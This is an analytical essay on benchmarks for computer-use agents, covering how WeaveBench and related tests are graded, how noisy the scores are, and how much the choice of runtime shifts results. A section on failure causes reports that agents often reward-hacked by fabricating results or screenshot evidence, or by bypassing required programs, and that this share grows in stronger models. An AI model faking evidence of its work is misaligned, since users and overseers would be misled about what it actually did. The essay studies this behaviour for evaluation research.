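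Both results fit the view that the tasks need visual information as well as commands. They don't show that agents need two separate sets of tools, or that the difficulty of combining them explains most of the low scores.

### An OSWorld agent that never saw the screen

Li and colleagues designed WeaveBench around both interfaces because they suspected that agents could do well on older GUI benchmarks without using the GUI. They tested this by running GPT-5.5 on OSWorld as two different agents. One saw screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. The other never saw the screen and worked only through typed commands and code, including code that controlled the browser.

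The evaluation left out the eight Google Drive tasks and replaced OSWorld's graders, which can reject a correct result if the agent reached it in an unexpected way. Instead, a GPT-5.5 judge inspected the virtual machine and decided whether each agent had achieved what the user wanted. The researchers reviewed the judge's reasoning by hand.

The agent that saw no screen passed 79.1% of tasks and the one with screenshots passed 77.3%, a difference well within chance. The agent without screenshots also needed about half as many turns, 14.3 per task against 29.0. It did better even in the image editor GIMP, passing 57.7% of tasks against 42.3%, but worse in the LibreOffice word processor, passing 78.3% against 87.0%. These results fit Epoch AI's estimate that agents can replace much of OSWorld's clicking with commands.

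The project page for *WeaveBench: A long-horizon, real-world benchmark for computer-use agents with hybrid interfaces* contrasts the 41.2% with the scores above 78% that models of the same generation reach on OSWorld-Verified. It attributes the gap to the difficulty of coordinating two interfaces over a long task. But WeaveBench also demands more files, requires documentary evidence and gives zero for a fabricated screenshot, and these differences would lower scores even if the second interface caused no trouble.

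OSWorld-MCP, another benchmark on the same page, makes the explanation less certain. It offers agents extra software tools alongside the GUI. Its best score is 43.3%, and the tools raised that score by only 3.2 points. Best scores can evidently be low even when a second interface makes little difference.

### Are the grades right?

WeaveBench's headroom depends heavily on what the judge can see. Li and colleagues regraded every run with a judge that saw only the finished files and didn't look for fabricated evidence, and all four models in the comparison scored much higher.

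| Model | Finished files only | Whole run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53.5% | 33.3% | 20.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.6% | 41.2% | 10.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.1% | 22.8% | 10.3 points |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 28.7% | 18.4% | 10.3 points |

Under the more lenient judge, the best score would have been 53.5%, the apparent headroom would have been 12 points smaller, and GPT-5.5 would have been ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. The 41.2% and 33.3% come from different runtimes, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the models, but it shows that the judging method can change which pairing leads.

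The stricter judge is the better choice for these tasks because an employer who asks for measurements would not accept invented ones, even in a correctly formatted file. Still, it may let doubtful cases pass, because it gives a zero for fabrication only when it is at least 85% confident and can quote the evidence. It can also misread a screenshot or reject an acceptable solution.

GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Its verdicts don't seem to have favoured its own runs, since the audit lowered its score more than any other model's, but this doesn't rule out smaller biases. Li and colleagues describe the human checks inconsistently. They write in the main text that they audited a sample of verdicts, but in an appendix that a co-author spot-checked every one. They don't report how often people agreed with the judge.

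Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that wrong verdicts could explain some, but not all, of the 59-point gap between the best pass rate and 100%. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 failed runs on five other benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong because of grader errors or broken tasks. Those benchmarks used scripted graders, so the rate may not apply to WeaveBench. If it did, about 10 of the leading pairing's 67 fail verdicts would be wrong, and counting all 10 as passes would raise its pass rate to 50%.

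### Why the agents failed

To investigate why agents failed, Li and colleagues collected 2,209 OpenClaw runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, including repeats and runs with different reasoning settings. Of these, 1,735 failed.

| Main cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 35.2% |
| Stopping early or losing track of a long task | 30.4% |
| Faulty reasoning and near misses | 21.0% |
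| Poor use of tools, or a blocked environment | 9.5% |
| Misreading the screen | 3.7% |

Reward hacking means trying to earn the score without doing the work it is supposed to measure. Here it mostly meant submitting made-up results or evidence, or bypassing a requirement to use a particular program. The agents were told not to fabricate anything. If they couldn't obtain a screenshot, they could instead skip it, leave a note explaining why, and lose credit for that item only.

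Part of the headroom on WeaveBench therefore comes from dishonesty rather than a lack of skill. A developer could raise a model's pass rate without teaching it anything new about computers, by training it to keep working when it would otherwise have faked a result. How much is uncertain, because an agent that honestly reports a missing item may still fail the task. In the comparison of judges, which gives a rough idea, GPT-5.5 failed 66.7% of tasks under the full audit, and about three in ten of those failures would have counted as passes if only the finished files had been judged.

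Reward hacking may become more prominent as models improve. Across 13 models, Li and colleagues found that it made up a larger share of failures in models with higher pass rates. Weaker models more often stopped without producing anything. Among the three strongest models, reward hacking accounted for 46% of GPT-5.5's failures, about 30% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 23% of GPT-5.4's.

In 30% of the reward hacking cases, or about a tenth of all failures, the agent had first run into a real fault in the environment, such as a program that would not start. The fault doesn't excuse the fabrication, but an honest agent might have failed those runs too.

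In one run without any fabrication, GPT-5.4 needed a program to analyse network traffic, but the program was missing from the machine and the sandbox blocked GPT-5.4 from installing it. Li and colleagues correctly blamed the environment, but the run still counted as a failure. *LongHorizon-Harness* reports a score of 0.92 on the same task with a different model and administrator rights, so the task was possible in a different set-up.

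Li and colleagues conclude that the main causes of failure lie in the models and not in the infrastructure, but their categories can't establish that. A label such as "stopped early" describes what happened in a run, but a runtime that checked the list of required files before accepting the model's answer might have prevented the early stop. The analysis also covers only OpenClaw, while the 41.2% pass rate came from Claude Code, so it includes none of the 67 failures in that evaluation.

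### How much of the 41.2% is luck?

The leading pairing passed 47 of 114 tasks. The formula from the previous section gives a standard error of √(0.412 × 0.588 ÷ 114), or 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 32% to 50%. Even at the top of that range, the pairing would fail about half the tasks, so sampling error alone can't account for the large headroom.

The interval is calculated as if Li and colleagues had chosen the pairing in advance, but they reported it as the best because it had the highest score. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose five pairings each had a true pass rate of 35% on similar tasks. On a sample of 114 tasks, the best of the five would score about 40% on average. The excess is smaller when all five attempt the same tasks, because an easy sample raises all their scores. If half the noise is shared in this way, the best would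 average just under 39%.

For the same reason, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code would probably score somewhat below 41.2% on a fresh set of tasks.

In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each of five set-ups three times on the same OSWorld tasks with GPT-5.4, and the best and worst runs of a set-up differed by 1.2 to 3.2 points. Their full system beat a version without its screenshot and mouse tools in two of the three rounds and lost to it by 3 points in the third. On a benchmark as small as WeaveBench, similar variation between runs would produce differences of roughly 2 to 6 points.

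### Were better pairings already available?

The best tested score probably overstates how well that pairing performs, but the best available pairing might score far higher. Li and colleagues tested 16 of the 40 possible pairings of their ten models and four runtimes, and eight of the models ran only in OpenClaw. The study also left out many runtimes, and people can write new ones quickly.

CUAWright is a good example, with only about 3,000 lines of code. Lu and colleagues kept the published settings for GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, with high reasoning effort and a limit of 200 steps, but replaced the runtime with CUAWright. Passes rose from 40 (35.1%) to 61 (53.5%). (GPT-5.5's score from the lenient judge was also 53.5%, but the two results are unrelated.) The gain of 18.4 points is about 2.8 standard errors even without comparing the results task by task, so it is unlikely to be luck.

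Lu and colleagues compared their result with the published score and did not run Codex CLI again. Li and colleagues warn in their dataset notes that the model behind a name can change, so an update to the model or the judge may account for some of the gap. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the tested pairings were not close to the best available, because GPT-5.5 was already in the original study and someone could have built a runtime like CUAWright by June.

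Not every new runtime helps this much. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 in Codex a set of tools that let it read and operate on-screen controls directly. Its partial score on WeaveBench was 9.4 points higher than the official OpenClaw result, but it passed only one more task, 24 instead of 23. With a rival set of tools, it passed 12. The first set evidently helped the model get further on tasks that it still failed.

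The official leaderboard had meanwhile barely changed. Yutori, a company that builds computer-use agents, keeps a copy of it, *WeaveBench Leaderboard* (2026). In the 22 July copy, the top pass rate is still 41.2%, and the only additions to the original 16 pairings are two Seed 2.1 models in Claude Code. They passed 30.7% and 28.9% of tasks, but their partial scores of 55.1% and 57.1% are both higher than the leader's 53.2%. The top pass rate may have stayed the same for six weeks because few people submitted results, rather than because the tasks are difficult.

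CUAWright's score of 53.5% reduces the headroom from 59 points to about 47. WeaveBench is still as useful, because a benchmark separates similar agents best at pass rates near 50%. Li and colleagues were right that their benchmark was not saturated in June, although 41.2% was well below what agents could already do. By August, *LongHorizon-Harness* had reported 80.7%, under somewhat different conditions.

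## Whether the model or the runtime earns the score

CUAWright's advantage over Codex CLI suggests that changing the runtime can greatly affect scores, but the same change can help one model and harm another. Li and colleagues ran their two strongest models in four runtimes, all with high reasoning effort and the same mouse-and-keyboard plugin.

| Runtime | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Opus minus GPT | Gap in standard errors |
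|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% | +26.3 points | 4.6 |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% | +1.8 points | 0.3 |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% | −3.5 points | 0.6 |
| Codex CLI | 13.2% | 35.1% | −21.9 points | 4.0 |
| Average | 29.4% | 28.7% | +0.7 points | 0.2 |

The last column is calculated from the totals, not task by task, so the two large gaps are probably even clearer than they look.

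On average, the models score almost the same, but each leads in its own maker's runtime. Opus 4.7 leads by 26 points in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 leads by 22 points in OpenAI's Codex CLI. In the two runtimes from neither company, the scores are too close to show which model is better.

### Main effects and interaction

A main effect is the average difference that one component makes. An interaction is the extent to which the effect of a runtime depends on which model runs in it. The four pairings in Claude Code and Codex CLI make the simplest example:

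- The model averages are (41.2 + 13.2) ÷ 2 = 27.2% for Opus 4.7 and (14.9 + 35.1) ÷ 2 = 25.0% for GPT-5.5, about 2 points apart.
- The runtime averages are 28.1% for Claude Code and 24.1% for Codex CLI, about 4 points apart.
- Moving from Codex CLI to Claude Code raises Opus 4.7 by 28.0 points and lowers GPT-5.5 by 20.2. The interaction contrast is the difference between those two effects, 28.0 − (−20.2), or 48.2 points.

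The contrast would be zero if the move affected both models equally. The observed contrast is six standard errors from zero, with a standard error of about 7.9 points. The two differences between the averages have standard errors of about 4 points each, and chance could easily explain both.

The contrast adds two gaps together, whereas a difference between averages halves them, so it is fairer to compare half the contrast, 24 points, with the 2- and 4-point differences between averages. That is still about six times the 4-point difference. The averages alone would predict a pass rate of 29% for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, which is 12 points too low.

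Results in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent help to explain the interaction between model and runtime. Opus 4.7 scores 6 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, and GPT-5.5 scores 2 points higher in Codex CLI than in OpenClaw, but both gains could be due to chance. In the rival company's runtime, Opus 4.7 scores 22 points lower than in OpenClaw (4.0 standard errors) and GPT-5.5 scores 18 points lower (3.3 standard errors). The interaction comes mostly from models doing worse in the rival's runtime, and only slightly, if at all, from their doing better in their own company's.

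Two smaller gaps are harder to judge. Opus 4.7 scored 13 points higher in Claude Code than in Hermes Agent (2.1 standard errors), and OpenClaw averaged 10 points higher than Codex CLI across the two models (2.4 standard errors). Either gap would be statistically significant on its own, but the table allows many such comparisons, and a few will look large by chance.

GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code together had 55 more passes on WeaveBench than the same models did with the runtimes swapped, and they had more in all eight categories. The gap was largest in web development, with a difference of 15 passes. GPT-5.5 passed 8 of the 15 web tasks in Codex CLI and none in Claude Code, while Opus 4.7 passed 8 in Claude Code and one in Codex CLI. A specific fault, such as a browser tool that one model could not use, might explain the web results, but a single fault would not easily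 explain the gaps in the other seven categories.

The interaction looks smaller in partial scores, with a contrast of 35 points instead of 48. Opus 4.7 passed 15 fewer tasks in Hermes Agent than in Claude Code but earned nearly the same share of the available credit (51.6% and 53.2%, respectively). Much of the difference in pass rate must come from runs that fell just short of the 0.8 needed to pass.

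### Eighteen models in five runtimes

Two models are too few to show how common such interactions are. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models in five runtimes (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and Pi), and a nineteenth in four of them, in November and early December 2026. Its 100 tasks reflect common requests to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant for a group from listings, emails and vouchers that contradict one another. Agents work through a terminal, tool calls and programming interfaces, with no graphical desktop. They pass a task only if they meet every correctness and safety check.

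Each pairing attempted every task three times at each of three effort settings, for a total of 84,600 attempts. Within a single runtime, the median gap between the best and worst of the 18 models was 47.9 points. For a single model, the median gap between its best and worst runtimes was 8.3 points. Among the five highest-scoring models, the median gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between runtimes.

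The gap between best and worst grows with the number of models or runtimes compared, and it depends on which ones the researchers included, so the first two figures don't show that the model matters almost six times as much as the runtime. GPT-6 Luna, which averaged 18.8%, widens the gap between models but is irrelevant to anyone choosing among the leaders. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that the top-five figures have the opposite problem, because models picked for their high scores are bound to have similar scores.

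Standard deviations are less sensitive to the number of models, and they make it possible to separate the main effect of the runtime from the interaction. Calculated from the published pass rates, in percentage points, they are:

| Source of variation | All 18 models | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between model averages | 14.5 | 1.6 |
| Differences between runtime averages | 0.9 | 2.3 |
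| Interaction, including chance | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Averaged across all 18 models, the runtimes score similarly, from 42.2% to 44.7%. Individual models' scores still change by several points between runtimes, and in different directions. Qwen 3.8 Flash had its best result in Codex, at 43.9%, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 19.6% there and at least 27.3% in every other runtime. Random variation between repeated attempts would alone produce a spread of less than 2 points, so most of the interaction between model and runtime is probably real.

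Among the top five models, the runtime averages differ more because Claude Code averages 56.5%, while the other runtimes average at least 60.8%. Four of those five models come from Anthropic's competitors, so the gap is partly the same penalty for running competitors' models in Claude Code that appeared on WeaveBench.

ShellBench allows a broader test of that penalty because it includes five OpenAI models and three from Anthropic. All eight scored higher in their own maker's runtime than in the rival's, but the average difference was 8 points, compared with 48 on WeaveBench, and varied a lot between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 9.3 points lower in Claude Code than in Codex, while the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 0.2 points lower. Out of all the runtimes tested, only two of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, scored highest in their own maker's.

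The contrast may be smaller because ShellBench has no GUI work, because its models and runtimes are about half a year newer, or because it needs no added plugin for controlling the screen. These differences occur together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, but there is little sign that this affected the results, since OpenClaw came third of the five.

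### Interactions without a home runtime

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired models with runtimes from other makers. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Codex CLI, OpenCode, Pi CLI and DeepAgents, with four attempts at every task. Their six benchmarks cover coding, terminal work, service requests, planning with long inputs, office work that spans several days, and the use of stored skills. They did not run DeepSeek on the last two because it can't process images. None of the benchmarks centres on operating a graphical desktop.

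The choice of runtime had a large effect on how the models compared. On 45 coding tasks from SWE-bench, MiniMax solved 62.8% in OpenCode and DeepSeek solved 32.2%. In Codex CLI, MiniMax solved 30.6% and DeepSeek solved 36.1%.

The better runtime also depends on the task. On LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with long inputs, the order reversed for MiniMax, which scored 21.0% in OpenCode and 87.0% in Codex CLI. All four models did best in Codex CLI, averaging 57%, more than twice their average in any other runtime. A runtime can therefore have a large average effect across models on one kind of task without being better in general.

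*WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports less extreme results. It tests four models in OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and Hermes Agent on 60 tasks that use command-line tools, web browsing, files and email. Scores are average partial credit. MiMo V2 Pro's score varied the most, from 29.9% in Claude Code to 48.1% in Hermes Agent. Between those two runtimes, it rose from last of the four models to second, while MiniMax M2.7 fell from second place to fourth.

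With only 60 tasks, an 18-point gap is about two standard errors if the tasks are treated as pass or fail. It is also the largest of 24 possible gaps between runtimes for the same model, so the true effect is probably smaller. Time limits are a plausible cause of the low scores in Claude Code. Ding and colleagues stop each run after 5 to 20 minutes, depending on the task, and agents in Claude Code more often ran out of time before producing anything to grade. A user without a deadline might see a smaller difference.

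Together, the three experiments make it very likely that interactions of 10 points or more are common in command-line work. There is much less evidence about work that combines commands with a graphical desktop, and it comes mainly from WeaveBench's eight pairings, which show one of the largest interactions.

### Assigning blame for a failure

Zhang and colleagues ask whether the model or the harness is to blame when an agent fails. They first separate whether the agent solved the task from whether the run ended properly, since a pass rate combines the two. They count a run as a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves something the grader can read, even if the answer is wrong.

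They then measure how far each pairing departs from what its two components would predict. If v is the rate of valid completion, the formula is:

interaction residual = v(pairing) − v(model's average) − v(runtime's average) + v(overall average)

A residual of zero means the pairing does as well as expected given the quality of its model and runtime. On the SWE-bench tasks, Kimi in Codex CLI had a residual of −17.6 points, while Qwen in the same runtime had +15.3. Codex CLI was unusually reliable with Qwen, so Kimi's low residual can't be explained simply by Codex CLI being unreliable at finishing coding tasks.

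How a run fails suggests where to look next. If it crashes or times out, Zhang and colleagues would examine how the model formats its actions and how the runtime recovers from errors. If it ends normally but leaves nothing to grade, they would examine how the agent decides to stop and how it submits its work. If the run is valid but the answer is wrong, they would check the record of the run for poor planning or for actions that never took place.

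The researchers' most puzzling result came from the office benchmark ClawMark, where Kimi scored 70.4% in OpenCode and 58.7% in DeepAgents, but only 12.0% in Codex CLI and 11.9% in Pi CLI. Almost every run in the two low-scoring runtimes ended normally. The researchers suspected that Kimi was planning actions without issuing them, so they searched for replies that contained neither an action nor any text, even though the model's reasoning included a next step.

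The audit found replies with a missing action in 40.5% of Kimi's runs in Pi CLI, 6.8% of those in Codex CLI and none in the other two runtimes. This is a real mismatch between Kimi and the first two runtimes, but it explains very little of the 58-point gap. The affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones in the same runtime, and most runs in Codex CLI did badly without any missing action.

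Even a perfect diagnosis might not settle whether the model or the runtime is at fault, because when the two don't fit together, changing either one could fix the problem. For example, a developer could train Kimi to write its actions in the form Pi CLI expects, or change Pi CLI to accept the form Kimi uses. Zhang and colleagues recommend both training models in several runtimes and building runtimes that adapt to the model. When a failure comes from the interaction between the two, this is more useful than deciding how much each is at fault.

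### Why a model might do badly in a rival's runtime

One explanation is that companies train their models in their own runtimes, so the models learn habits that don't transfer to other runtimes. OpenAI confirms part of this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where it writes that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning as a conversation continues and to work from a summary when the conversation grows too long. Its Codex and ChatGPT products handle conversations the same way. A runtime that discards the reasoning would put such a model in an unfamiliar situation.

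The results on WeaveBench fit this explanation, and so does the direction of all eight comparisons on ShellBench. But it can't explain every result. None of the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had its home runtime among the four tested, yet model and runtime still interacted strongly. Most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models on ShellBench did best in a runtime their own developer hadn't made. GPT-5.5 got its highest score on WeaveBench in CUAWright, which OpenAI didn't make. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model in different runtimes and then swap the runtimes, but few people outside the large companies could afford it.

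Tool formats are another possible cause of the interaction Li and colleagues found between model and runtime. Runtimes give their tools different names and arguments, and a model may misuse a tool that looks almost like one it knows. Li and colleagues suggest this cause themselves, along with the wording of instructions and the design of the loop. Their records show that a model can bring strong habits with it. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 controlled the mouse, keyboard and windows by typed command 521 times, even though it had dedicated tools for clicking and typing. A runtime that handled typed commands differently could disrupt those habits. But their failure analysis covers only OpenClaw, so it can't show what went wrong when the two models ran in each other's home runtimes.

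There is even less evidence about prompt conventions, the way a runtime words and arranges its standing instructions. Switching from Codex CLI to Claude Code changes the instructions, the tools and the loop at once, so the effect of the instructions can't be separated from the rest. Koc and colleagues note that their comparison has the same limitation. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to put one runtime's instructions into another and change nothing else.

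A more mundane possibility is a fault in the connection between the model and the runtime. A model often reaches another company's runtime through an intermediate service or a different programming interface, and settings can get lost on the way. OpenAI reports that it has more than once traced a surprisingly low public score to a generic runtime that dropped the model's reasoning. If that happened to GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, the 14.9% would reflect a poor connection more than a deep incompatibility, and a small repair might remove most of the penalty.

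Training is probably part of the reason models do worse in a rival's runtime, since the drop is consistent on ShellBench. But the average drop there is small, so training is unlikely to explain the whole 48-point contrast on WeaveBench.

### Which comparison is fair?

Because of these interactions, researchers can't rank models without first choosing how to pair them with runtimes. They commonly run every model in one runtime, run each in its maker's own runtime, or run each in the best runtime anyone has found for it. The WeaveBench results depend on which option they choose.

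| Rule | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% | Opus clearly ahead |
| Everyone in Codex CLI | 13.2% | 35.1% | GPT clearly ahead |
| Everyone in OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% | Too close to separate |
| Each in its maker's runtime | 41.2% | 35.1% | Too close to separate |
| Best found, including CUAWright | 41.2% | 53.5% | GPT ahead, after an unequal search |

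The dispute became public over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from outside computer use. Agents play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. The organiser, ARC Prize, ran every model in the same simple runtime. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%.

OpenAI objected that the runtime discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history. When the company kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use the settings its customers use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

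A shared runtime prevents companies from gaining an advantage through extra software, and it lets researchers attribute differences in score under those conditions to the models. But it can still favour some models by removing something that others rely on.

In September, ARC Prize began to report both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses one to compare models through the same minimal interface and the other to measure how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard runtime and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps its reasoning and summarises long conversations. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

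The same games were close to saturated with the adapter but had plenty of headroom in the standard runtime. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish its weakest setting from its strongest. In the standard runtime, the same settings produced scores from 17.5% to 62.7%.

Publishing two scores also makes it easier to misinterpret one of them. The adapter added 37 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings on the public games, so the runtime can't account for all of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* nevertheless credits the runtime with that score. The opposite mistake is to credit the newer model with the whole difference between 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%.

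Testing each model in its maker's runtime measures a combination that many customers will use. The drawback is that companies often improve the model and the runtime at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a faster version of Codex alongside the new model and reported that together they completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. This result is useful to customers, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain if the model ran in a different runtime.

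A model's best score in any runtime is the hardest kind to compare fairly, because people may have spent weeks tuning a runtime for one model and no time on another. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that figure for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own runtime, against 30.16% in the official one. ARC-AGI-3 has a public and a semi-private set of games, and the two scores are comparable only if they cover the same games. If they do, the official score was a poor guide to what the model could achieve with better software. Even so, a runtime tuned to a particular set of games may not work as well on others.

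Despite these problems, the best score found is the right one for measuring headroom, because testing every model in the same runtime can hide progress. If Li and colleagues had run the same two models only in Hermes Agent, their best WeaveBench score would have been 31.6%.

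## Which parts of a runtime move the score

To find out which parts of a runtime matter, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change one part at a time. Few experiments do this perfectly, but several come close. The largest gain in these experiments came from changing how an agent keeps track of a long task.

### Keeping track of a long task

In most runtimes, one growing conversation holds the user's request, the screenshots, the results of commands, and the agent's own view of what it has finished. If the agent wrongly concludes early on that it has saved a chart, that mistake stays in the history, and later decisions build on it.

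*LongHorizon-Harness* describes a layer that runs on top of an existing runtime, such as Claude Code, and divides the work among three agents. All three normally use the same model, but they have separate contexts and different permissions. They work in rounds:

1. The manager keeps a written record of the task's requirements, the files produced so far and the facts discovered. It marks each entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It has no access to the computer. It chooses one unfinished piece of work and writes a short contract that states the goal, the conditions for success and any limits.
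2. The executor carries out that contract through either the screen or the command line. It starts with a fresh context and has up to 30 minutes. When it stops, the runtime throws away its history and keeps only a short report.
3. The auditor inspects the computer to see what actually changed. It can open files, read logs and look at the screen, but it may not alter the work. It sees the executor's report but not the executor's reasoning.
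4. The manager updates the record from the audit, not from the executor's claims, and then starts another round or stops.

In one WeaveBench task, an executor had to take a screenshot of a particular view of a scheduling program, but it captured the wrong view and saved it under the correct file name. The auditor noticed the mismatch, and the manager sent a new executor to capture the right view.

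In another task, a dialog box in the network analyser Wireshark stopped responding. An agent in plain Claude Code recognised the problem but kept returning to the dialog for more than 400 steps, and scored 0.59. With the three-agent loop, the manager recorded which evidence was still missing, and later executors went straight to that evidence. This run scored 0.92.

These examples match the two most common causes of failure that Li and colleagues found on WeaveBench, which were faking evidence and either stopping early or losing track. During the run, the auditor also does much of what WeaveBench's judge does afterwards, so the loop suits this benchmark particularly well.

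### How much the loop adds

The evidence is strongest on WeaveBench and much weaker elsewhere.

| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate without the loop | Pass rate with it | Were other conditions the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | Nearly |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | Yes |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | No |
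| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | No |

On WeaveBench, the loop raised the number of passes from 59 to 92 with the same model, judge, and underlying version of Claude Code. The gain is almost five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers added a tool that saves the current screen as a file, which helps with the screenshots that some tasks require as evidence. They don't make clear whether the plain Claude Code agent also had this tool, so the comparison may have been less even.

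The loop also used 2.3 times as many tokens, so other kinds of extra effort, such as letting the plain agent check its work and try again, might produce some of the same gain. The researchers didn't test that, and they didn't remove the manager, the auditor or the fresh contexts one at a time, so their result shows that the whole loop helps but not which part helps most.

The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the 17 games tasks and published task-by-task scores for them. If a score of 0.8 or more counts as a pass, the loop raised Qwen from 5 passes to 10 and Opus from 7 to 12. The similar gains suggest that the loop does more than make up for a weak model, though 17 tasks are too few to be sure.

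*LongHorizon-Harness* emphasises that the loop rescues runs that would otherwise fail almost completely. Six of Qwen's games scores rose from nearly zero to between 0.30 and 0.92, which improved the partial score a lot, but only one of the six reached the pass mark. The other four new passes were near misses that had scored between 0.72 and 0.75.

The change in token use depended on the model. Qwen's average on the games tasks rose from 10.7 million tokens to 34.3 million, but Opus's fell from 16.5 million to 11.1 million. The researchers suggest that a stronger model completes each contract in fewer attempts, which seems plausible.

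On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the loop scored 7.5 points higher and used 24% fewer tokens. With only 89 tasks, even at three runs each, this gain could be chance. The pass rate rose from 59% to 89% in system administration but fell from 79% to 67% in data science and from 92% to 75% in mathematics. An auditor can confirm that a program is installed, but it may approve a wrong answer if the real test is hidden or the model doesn't understand the problem.

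The OSWorld 2.0 results are not a fair test of the loop. The Qwen baseline is the official run, which took one screen action at a time with the model's reasoning mode turned off. The new run had command-line tools and maximum reasoning effort, and it used a different model for the parts of the grading that need judgment. Any of these could explain the increase from three passes to nine.

The comparison with Opus 4.7 is also between an official screen-only run and one with command-line tools. The loop passed eight tasks that the official run failed, and failed three that the official run passed. The net gain of five tasks is only about 1.6 standard errors. On two of the three lost tasks, the score fell from full marks to zero.

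### What 80.7% means for WeaveBench's headroom

*LongHorizon-Harness* points out that 80.7% is nearly double the official best of 41.2%, but the two results differ in model, judge and agent permissions as well as runtime. The Qwen agent had root privileges (full control of the virtual machine), while the official agents had ordinary user accounts. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the new runs, and GPT-5.5 judged the official ones.

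These conditions may have made the benchmark easier. Even without the loop, Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 51.8% of tasks, 10 points more than the official best by Opus 4.7 in the same runtime. On OSWorld 2.0, however, Qwen passed only 2.8% of tasks, compared with 13.9% for Opus. Part of that gap may come from reasoning effort, which was set to maximum for Opus and turned off for Qwen. Opus 4.7 in plain Claude Code also passed more of the 17 games tasks under the new conditions, 7 compared with 4 in the official runs, although a difference of three tasks could easily be luck.

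The best estimate is that the loop adds 29 points (from 51.8% to 80.7%), rather than 39.5 points (from 41.2%).

Still, the result weakens the claim that WeaveBench was *far* from saturated, because it cuts the gap between the best score and 100% from 59 points to 19. The model had already appeared in the *OSWorld 2.0* results in June, the month WeaveBench came out. Like CUAWright's score, this suggests that much of the apparent headroom was already attainable.

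WeaveBench isn't saturated at 80.7%. If its tasks were all equally hard, it would need about 1.6 times as many to separate two agents as well as it would near 50%, which is a modest loss. One high score also can't show that the top systems now have similar scores.

The remaining headroom is uneven across task categories, though. The Qwen agent passed all 17 document tasks, so a better agent couldn't score higher on them. Fifteen of the Qwen agent's 22 failures were in games, web development and 3D design.

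### The step budget

Changing the step budget can move a score almost as much as changing the runtime, without altering any software. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which combines official results with scores reported elsewhere, gives partial scores for several models at three step budgets.

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
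| Navigator n2 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 8.2% | 16.6% | 22.3% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 26 points at 150 steps but by only 0.4 points at 500 steps. Whether GPT-5.5 looks much better at computer use or equal to Opus 4.7 therefore depends on the number of steps.

The reason is that Opus 4.7 takes many more steps. In the 500-step runs, it averaged 318 steps per task, while GPT-5.5 averaged 95. A limit of 150 steps cuts off a large part of Opus's work but rarely affects GPT-5.5.

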